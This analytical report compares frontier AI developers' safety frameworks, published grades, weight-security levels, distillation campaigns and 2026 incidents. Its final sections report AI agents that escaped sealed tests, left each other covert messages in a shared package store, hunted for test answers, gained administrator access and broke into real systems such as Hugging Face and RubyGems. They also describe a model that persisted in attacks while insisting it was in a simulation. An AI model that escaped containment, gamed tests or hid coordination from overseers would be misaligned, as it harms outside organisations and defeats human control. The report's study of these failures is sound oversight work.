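The other exercise looked only at safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest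 possible standard.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, had 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and Nvidia 16% each. Magic had 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get, under the usual weights, if it adopted the best provision found at any company for each criterion. For example, suppose two criteria have equal weight, and one company scores 75% and 10% on them while another scores 25% and 50%. The companies average 42.5% and 37.5%, but the ceiling is the average of 75% and 50%, which is 62.5%.

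No company leads on every criterion. If one did, the ceiling would equal its score, but the ceiling is 54%, which is 20 points above Anthropic's score and three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

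A company that matched the best performer in each of the four groups would score 37.5%, so most of the possible gain comes from combining individual provisions within each group. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision comes from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). For example, G42 has a committee of managers dedicated to AI risk, which nine of the others lack altogether. Nvidia holds regular safety drills. Cohere, which ranks last overall, has the clearest method for deciding which risks to deal with first.

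Variation has some value here because companies can copy better provisions from one another, which they couldn't do if they all had the same median framework. The value is greatest in governance, where good provisions exist but few companies use them. Even the best provisions for analysing risks are weak, so someone would have to invent better ones. The same is true of measures against loss of control, where the median score is 6% and the highest, OpenAI's, is 30%.

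There are reasons to doubt that 54% is easy to reach. A provision that works at one company may not work at another. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments, because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework.

Part of the gap may be an effect of the method, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores that the graders set too high. If all twelve companies were identical and the graders' errors had a standard deviation of five points, the ceiling would still be about eight points above the average score. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since many of the best provisions have no counterpart in other frameworks.

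### What triggers action, and who decides

The frameworks have similar outlines, but their details vary a good deal. METR lists elements they share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing. In the table, Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. For the other developers, the triggers and responses are those that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, and the last column adds the institute's findings from June 2026.

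| Developer | One capability that triggers action | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon | Filters, vetted access for exempt users, security controls | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development | Company leadership, advised by a safety group, though the board can reverse its decisions |
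| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerating AI research compared with historical rates | Stronger security and a written safety argument | Unclear |
| Meta | Automating a complete break-in at a well-protected company | Stop development if safeguards fail | A leadership team, with no board power over releases |
| xAI | Helping with attacks that kill over 100 people or cost over $1 billion | May temporarily shut the system down | No defined authority |
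| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No published framework | None published | None published |

OpenAI's trigger is unusually precise. In 2025, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. Anthropic's current policy gives some numbers for AI research. The threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

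A company still has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of this threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two labs with identical thresholds could therefore reach different conclusions about similar models. As in the unilateralist's curse, the more optimistic lab would be the one to go ahead.

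Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. In the same case, it recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to bypass reliably. So the company with the highest grades promises less than it thinks safety requires from the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place.

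Anthropic also publishes safety goals and reports whether it has met them. One goal, described in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal system for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays people to find such flaws. Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal almost three months early. The goal is more specific than most framework commitments, although Anthropic both set it and judged the result.

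Ten of the twelve frameworks in Stelling and colleagues' study set out a fairly clear procedure for deciding whether to release a model, but executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse the leadership's decision. At Anthropic, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. The institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement.

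Even without a published framework, the Chinese companies must follow national rules that require them to file details of their algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. But the institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI. The rules may therefore lead Chinese labs to handle everyday harms more similarly without specifying how to handle dangerous capabilities. Mistral and Z.ai promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, but neither had done so by June 2026.

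### Reports on testing and internal use

A framework describes what a company intends to do, while system cards and similar reports describe tests it has already run. The institute's reviewers compared the tests run on each company's flagship model.

| Developer | What the reviewers credited | What they found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The widest range of risks, varied outside testing | Outside testing before broad internal use |
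| Anthropic | Strong tests for automated AI research, scheming and misalignment | An independent audit, more outside testing |
| Google DeepMind | Documented tests, outside partners | Detail in its model cards, a formal audit |
| Meta | More internal and outside tests than before | Tests for manipulation |
| xAI | Little | Tests of AI research ability, thorough methods |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Little or nothing | Most kinds of test |

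Scheming here means a model covertly works toward aims its developer doesn't share. Thorough methods matter because a model may not show everything it can do unless testers give it good tools and instructions. If xAI and OpenAI both reported that a model had failed a dangerous task, OpenAI's result would be stronger evidence that the model couldn't do it.

The reviewers also found gaps that the companies share. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, in which one group attempts a dangerous task, or a safe substitute, with the model's help and another group attempts it without. Almost none had an independent review of its tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. More variety in testing would help, since labs with the same blind spot can all miss the same danger. Bengio and colleagues add that models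 increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, so even a well-documented result can mislead.

Companies don't always publish a system card when they release a model. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without one, although its framework included a commitment to share test results. In the 2025 frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft committed to publishing at least some information about their tests. Google DeepMind did not, though it publishes model cards.

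In addition to system cards, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports. The first appeared in February 2026, and the company plans another every three to six months. They go further than the system cards because they must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

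The August report also covers unreleased models, the company's review of models before internal use, and its monitoring of them afterwards. Internal use matters because a lab can use a powerful model in its own research long before customers see it. A system card published on release day may therefore come too late to serve as a warning about loss of control inside the lab.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well above those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start when the company makes that judgement, which could be some time after employees begin using the model. Only OpenAI has told the institute how its outside testing relates to internal use, and it said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use by its staff. Google DeepMind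 has added internal use to its framework. Differences between labs are hardest to see in internal use, although in Gan's model the danger comes from a lab's research.

Outside review could fill some of this gap. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's current policy lets outside reviewers of its Risk Reports publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But it requires such a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

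Employees are another source of information about internal use. By June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or published related arrangements, such as an anonymous hotline. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from disparaging it.

A different index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures openness more broadly, including openness about training data and environmental effects. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave IBM 95 points out of 100 and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each, with the largest labs in the middle. The average was 40, well below the year before (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). The index is now dated, because the models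 it scored include OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

IBM's score shows why openness is a poor measure of safety at the frontier. A company that builds modest models for business can describe them fully with little downside, and has few dangerous capabilities to report. The low scores are more informative, because xAI disclosed nothing about its model's risks or what it did to reduce them. Stanford HAI's companion article, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, and less on industry-wide incentives. If so, the race can't fully explain the differences between labs, which disclose very different amounts under similar competitive pressure.

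### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute's index partly rewards companies for answering its survey. The five that returned it in 2026 are the five with the highest scores, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition for which it stopped replying. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the answers also give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator, which measures a company's policy views more than its precautions, is whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

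Leaving out information sharing makes little difference, however. Averaging the letter grades in the other five areas gives Anthropic 2.4 and Mistral 0, and the only change in the order is that Alibaba Cloud overtakes Z.ai. This is only a partial correction, because the grades for risk assessment and frameworks also depend on published documents.

The grades for current harms draw on benchmark results and incidents, so they depend least on such documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both get a C- for current harms, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta, but both fail in risk assessment. These two companies are therefore probably not as far behind as their missing documents make them appear. This explanation is weaker for DeepSeek and Mistral, which also did badly on the benchmarks.

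Companies certainly do some safety work that they don't publish. Alibaba has safety staff both in the team that builds its Qwen models and in its security department. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give regulators a safety framework, which the public may never see. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It didn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough to judge.

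Companies also do less than their documents promise in some cases and more in others. The missing Grok 4 card is one shortfall. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The reviewers thought the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud fell short of the companies' policies.

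On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would hold back its newest model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes this as a pause in general release, which is a smaller step than a pause in development. Anthropic's policy leaves most such decisions to the company's discretion, so a grade based on the policy's text would not have predicted the delay.

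Stelling and colleagues note that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything. The rankings also depend on what each study measures. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind in their study because Meta commits more firmly in its framework to modelling threats and monitoring released models, whereas the institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The two studies otherwise rank the five developers they share in the same order, but they aren't fully independent because the institute borrowed its framework indicators and some evidence from SaferAI.

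Small differences in the index deserve little weight. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The scorecard lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C, but the accompanying text lists it as a C+. The gap between the three leaders and the bottom five is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

Converting grades to risk is the hardest step, because a grade is closer to a measure of effort than to a probability of catastrophe, and nobody knows how much risk one grade point removes. If the nine companies' models were equally capable and each point halved a company's hazard, Mistral's hazard would be five times Anthropic's, and the nine hazards would add up to 14% more than if every company had the average score. If each point instead cut the hazard to a tenth, Mistral's would be more than 200 times Anthropic's, and the total would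 be almost three times as high as with equal scores.

Variation in the grades raises total risk in both cases, for the same reason that unequal effort did in the earlier examples, but the size of the increase depends almost entirely on the assumption. The models also differ in capability, so a low grade matters far more for a frontier model than for a less capable one.

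## Security compared, and how capability reaches other developers

A lab can test its model thoroughly, block dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but none of this helps once somebody else has a copy of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that a thief could redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Running a copy is also cheap. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites a cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and less than half a cent for a model to produce about 750 words.

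Theft is therefore the clearest candidate for the weakest-link rule, since one successful theft undoes the precautions of every lab with a similar model. But a badly guarded lab matters only if its models are capable enough to be worth stealing.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including government officials and security staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal a model. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group.

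| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that limits copying, two independent layers of defence |
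| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

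RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A lab that implements every SL4 measure has therefore met a rough expert estimate of what would stop an intelligence agency.

AI may also be making attackers more capable. RAND expects state agencies to hold large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of such flaws, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. A criminal group with a similar model could attempt attacks that only states could carry out in 2024. Defenders can use the same tools to repair their systems, but stealing such a model from one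 lab could still make it easier to steal from the others.

### Which lab's security counts

Each of RAND's attacker groups can do everything the groups below it can, so an attacker able to steal from a well-guarded lab can also steal from a badly guarded one. This is the correlated case from the earlier arithmetic, in which the chance of at least one failure depends only on the worst lab.

Suppose there are two labs whose security levels average SL3, and each level reliably stops the attackers it is meant to stop. The table shows the best model that each attacker can steal.

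| Attacker | Both labs at SL3 | SL2 and SL4, equally capable models | SL4 leader, SL2 lab a year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hackers, moderate effort | None | None | None |
| Crime syndicate | None | Frontier model | Year-old model |
| Intelligence agency, standard operation | Frontier model | Frontier model | Year-old model |
| Most capable state, top priority | Frontier model | Frontier model | Frontier model |

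If labs have equally capable models, differences in their security can only help thieves, who can target the least secure lab. But when the more capable lab also has better security, the difference protects the frontier model from everyone except the most capable states. The weakest-link rule therefore holds among labs with comparable models, but risk across the whole industry also depends on whether security rises with capability.

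A year-old model may not be worth stealing, because thieves can instead download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Only labs ahead of the best open-weight models have much worth stealing, and there are probably only a handful of them. A lab can join that group with a single successful training run, but some of RAND's higher-level security measures could take years to put in place.

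Labs have a stronger private reason to invest in security than in most other precautions, because a theft can ruin their business. This should make them less likely than contributors in the weakest-link model to match the lowest standard. They still have no business reason to count the harm a theft does to everyone else, and strong security slows down their researchers. RAND's experts argued most about measures that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

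### What the leading labs promise

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced security measures called ASL-3 to protect its model weights from non-state attackers. They include requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic expects to tighten the data limits until even an attacker who has broken in would struggle to copy the weights before being noticed. Its policy at the time covered criminal groups, corporate espionage teams, ordinary insiders and untargeted state programmes, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

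The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve these protections. For models that could automate AI research or replace the rare specialists needed for new biological weapons, it recommends roughly SL4 across the industry, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. According to GovAI, the company's reason is that it might fall behind if its rivals didn't do the same.

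The weakest-link model partly supports Anthropic. If an equally capable rival stays at SL3, an intelligence agency can steal the rival's model instead, so SL4 at Anthropic protects little beyond its own business. This argument doesn't hold when Anthropic is clearly ahead, because no rival then has a comparable model to steal. The policy accounts for this with a stricter commitment that applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

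Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new version's standard for misuse risks, Security Level 2+, adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. SL3 is meant to stop largely the same attackers, so Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to be preparing for similar opponents despite the different labels.

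The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" dangerous capability, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High capability triggers security controls but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. This gap became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and recommends security controls to the outside organisations that test it.

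Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their weak security matters against crime syndicates once these developers have models worth stealing. Against a determined state, differences among the leading labs probably matter less, because all of them may be vulnerable. One lab reaching SL4 would help only if its models were more capable than the other labs'. Otherwise, every lab with comparable models would have to reach it.

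An industry-wide agreement could lower the level of security labs need. Anthropic recommends basing the required security on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so members would not have to guard against theft by one another. If the most capable states joined, labs might no longer need protection against the attackers that are hardest to stop. The regime would have to be very reliable, though, because labs would be less well defended against a state that secretly broke the agreement.

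### What outsiders can check

Labs don't publish the security levels they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker can only estimate them, and says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. That would fall short even of SL2, which requires labs to keep weights on servers.

Framework scores help only a little in comparing security. Under risk treatment, Stelling and colleagues assess "containment", meaning security controls that prevent theft or stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. They found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, which leaves outsiders nothing to inspect.

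An outside critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage covers spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that the company probably falls short. An outsider would need confidential details to decide whether the critique is right. Anthropic commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its procedures and does not test whether a thief could get in.

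Some secrecy is reasonable because a full description of a lab's defences would help attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out details partly for that reason. A government or trusted auditor could compare labs through confidential inspections without publishing their weaknesses.

Under its roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The company has built a prototype of how its work would run under extreme security, but without the matching physical protections. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. So even a lab with unusually detailed public plans could have a much more dangerous model before its security is ready.

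### Failures so far

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is only weak evidence of good security. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Leading models have also leaked permanently. RAND cites one from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in early 2024, though it treats only one as a clear case. Intruders have broken into AI companies' other systems too, including Microsoft's email.

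In the summer of 2026, models escaped from test environments. Johnson reports escapes by models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies, and says some of the models hacked into real systems while pursuing a goal. Axios describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but they show that labs' barriers around their most capable systems can fail.

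The four named companies also have the four highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index. Their models may be better at escaping, or the companies may look harder for escapes and report them more often. Either way, a company's good grades for policies and testing are not enough to infer that it contains its models well.

A lab's methods can leak even if its weights are perfectly protected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways this can happen and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough. Employees who change jobs can also take the methods with them. A rival that learns the methods still needs chips and data to train its own model, so the first lab usually has more time than it would if its weights were stolen.

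### Copying a model by asking it questions

A developer can use distillation to gain some of a stronger model's capability without breaking in to steal its weights. The developer sends the model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and uses them to train its own model. It then decides for itself what safeguards to add.

In September 2026, three US security agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The agencies say this practice greatly shortened development times and was the core of the companies' strategy.

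One of their examples shows how quickly capability can spread. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds. By September, the agencies were reporting that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train its Kimi K3 model.

The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. They object to its scale, its use to target restricted capabilities, and the evasion of companies' terms and regional limits.

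Public evidence doesn't establish how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role across China's AI sector. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in the second half of 2025, and R1 appeared early that year, so they can't explain its original release, though they could have helped with later versions.

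The volume of distilled text doesn't settle how much it helps a developer either. RAND mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, which would be roughly 2.5 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be 0.4% of that. But a small set of good answers can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text, especially in the later stages of training, when the model learns to reason or write software. To measure the effect, someone would have to train similar models with and without the distilled data.

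Blocking distillation is partly a weakest-link problem, because a distiller blocked by one lab can turn to another with a similar model. The agencies say the Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers and tried to take the best capabilities of each American model. They therefore recommend that American companies share what they detect and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm customers whom a lab wrongly suspects.

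### Releasing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without having to steal them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people can run such models on their own machines, which can help hospitals and banks protect their data but makes misuse harder to monitor. The developer also can't recall the copies. Very large models are somewhat easier to control, because their users are more likely to need commercial data centres, where a legal order to take a model down can have some effect.

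Capability can spread through distillation and then open release. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and V3, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K2. If the agencies are right about how the companies trained these models, some capability passed from closed American models to Chinese developers and then to anyone with suitable hardware. At each step, a different company decided which safeguards to keep.

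A closed lab's safeguards can prevent misuse of a capability only until open models catch up. If that takes six months, closed labs' filters can keep a dangerous capability away from the public for about six months after its first release. After that, the differences between careful and careless closed labs matter much less for that capability, because misusers can use an open model instead. Governments and companies can use the delay to repair software or prepare defences. Labs often have stronger models that they haven't released, so the delay may be longer when measured from the first internal use.

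### Counting the copies

A careful lab's effect on aggregate risk therefore includes what other developers do with the capabilities it creates. Suppose, in an invented example, that a careful lab releases a model with a dangerous new capability and safeguards that keep the model's hazard to 0.1% a month. A less careful lab would take 12 months to develop the same capability alone, but by distilling the careful lab's model, it catches up in six. The less careful lab's version has a hazard of 1% a month.

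In the first year, the careful lab's model adds a hazard of 1.2%, and having the less careful lab's distilled copy six months earlier adds 6%, more than four fifths of the total. If distillation saved the second lab only one month, the copy would add 1%, less than half the total. The risk that careful labs create by advancing the frontier therefore depends heavily on how much time distillation saves the labs behind them.

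In the six-month case, delaying the copy by one month would remove more hazard than halving the hazard of the careful lab's own model. The delay would also help preserve the lead that lets the leader be cautious. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could intensify racing, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is already cutting corners halves its safety level if it loses half its lead. Its safety level would fall less if the follower could imitate the leader but not overtake it.

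Delaying a model's release also delays distillation, because outsiders can't query the model until they have access to it. If the careful lab in the example postponed its release by six weeks, as Anthropic did in November, the first-year hazard would fall by 1.5 percentage points at the less careful lab that copies it, but by only 0.15 points at the careful lab. Most of that benefit would disappear if a rival released an equally capable model during those six weeks, because the less careful lab could distil that one instead.

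## Where tests and incidents locate the harm

The most serious known accidents of 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four developers with the highest safety grades, so better grades have not simply meant less harm. Misuse that takes little skill follows weak safeguards more closely, and xAI's Grok is the clearest case. Both patterns can hold because breaking into a company's computers takes a very capable model, while making a degrading picture of someone does not.

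### One test, several developers

Companies' own results are hard to compare, so the best evidence on safeguards comes from outsiders who run the same tests on several developers' models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

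Those models are now out of date, and CAISI works for a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, but test design alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Repeated attempts would narrow the gap, though. A model that complies 8% of the time would comply at least once in ten independent attempts 57% of the time. A lab that notices the first few attempts and closes the account therefore prevents much more misuse than refusals alone would.

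Other tests rank developers less clearly. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of testing tools from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combines more than 20 safety benchmarks. No model it tested did best in every category of severe risk. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking came last on manipulation despite ranking near the top elsewhere, and some lower-tier models led on particular risks. Closed models kept a clear advantage over open ones when requests combined text with images.

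This unevenness helps anyone looking for a weak spot, as in the earlier case of two labs with opposite strengths. Suppose each of five equally capable models is weak in a fifth of the categories, independently of the others. Someone who wants to misuse a model and can choose among all five will find a weak one in 67% of the categories.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a test that unintentionally compared two leading developers' models. It made 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, with the models' usual filters off and internet access deliberately on. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such incidents, reports that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 cases. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a few involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as the institute knows, none did real harm. Ranking the two companies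 would require knowing how many attempts each model made, but the cases show that high grades don't guarantee restraint once the filters are off.

More official comparisons may follow. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website, according to Fortune (2026).

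### Break-ins during safety tests

Developers often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They switch off the filters that would stop a customer from using the model this way, so that they can measure its full ability. The exercise is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. In 2026 several models reached real systems, and some agents in other kinds of tests and in training also gained access they shouldn't have had.

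| Developer | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models escaped a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI identified its models five days later |
| OpenAI | An agent reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June | The Australian government revealed it in September |
| OpenAI | Agents attacked RubyGems, a public software repository, in May | Outside researchers reported it in September |
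| Anthropic | Claude models broke into real systems in four incidents, the earliest in January | Anthropic searched its records and published the results from July to September |
| Anthropic | A model submitted 20 US visa applications, and a model sent police a false homicide tip | Anthropic reported the cases in October |
| Meta | A Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company | The Information reported it in August and Meta confirmed it |
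| Google | Gemini models broke into three companies' systems in May | The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September and Google confirmed it |

The Hugging Face case was the most elaborate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been working separately began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. They found ways onto the internet and looked for the answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Many of them already had the correct answer but continued because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

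In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what this meant. They had the package store rebuilt and restarted the tests. A company can thus document its tests well and still fail to pass a warning between teams. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement that Hugging Face's staff had detected and stopped the intrusion on their side.

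In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), security specialist Katie Moussouris criticised all three companies that had reported accidents by early August, saying she was surprised they weren't watching such tests in real time. If the developers who test most thoroughly share this weakness, copying their practices would spread it.

### The same mistake at four labs

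Most of the other break-ins began differently. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes those at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors that left a supposedly closed test connected to the internet. The outside testing company Irregular was involved at both companies, and it made a similar error in tests of Google's and OpenAI's models. Models from four developers therefore faced roughly the same situation but didn't all behave the same way.

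In Google's case, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini found or guessed passwords for three companies' systems, but ended each intrusion once it worked out that the system was real. Google's head of security engineering said that "the model acted appropriately" (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). That description is generous, because Gemini had already broken into real companies' systems, though stopping was clearly better than continuing.

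Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was a real company, but carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a real system, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Mythos 5 did worst, uploading a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the evidence clearer, the model still attacked until the proof was unambiguous.

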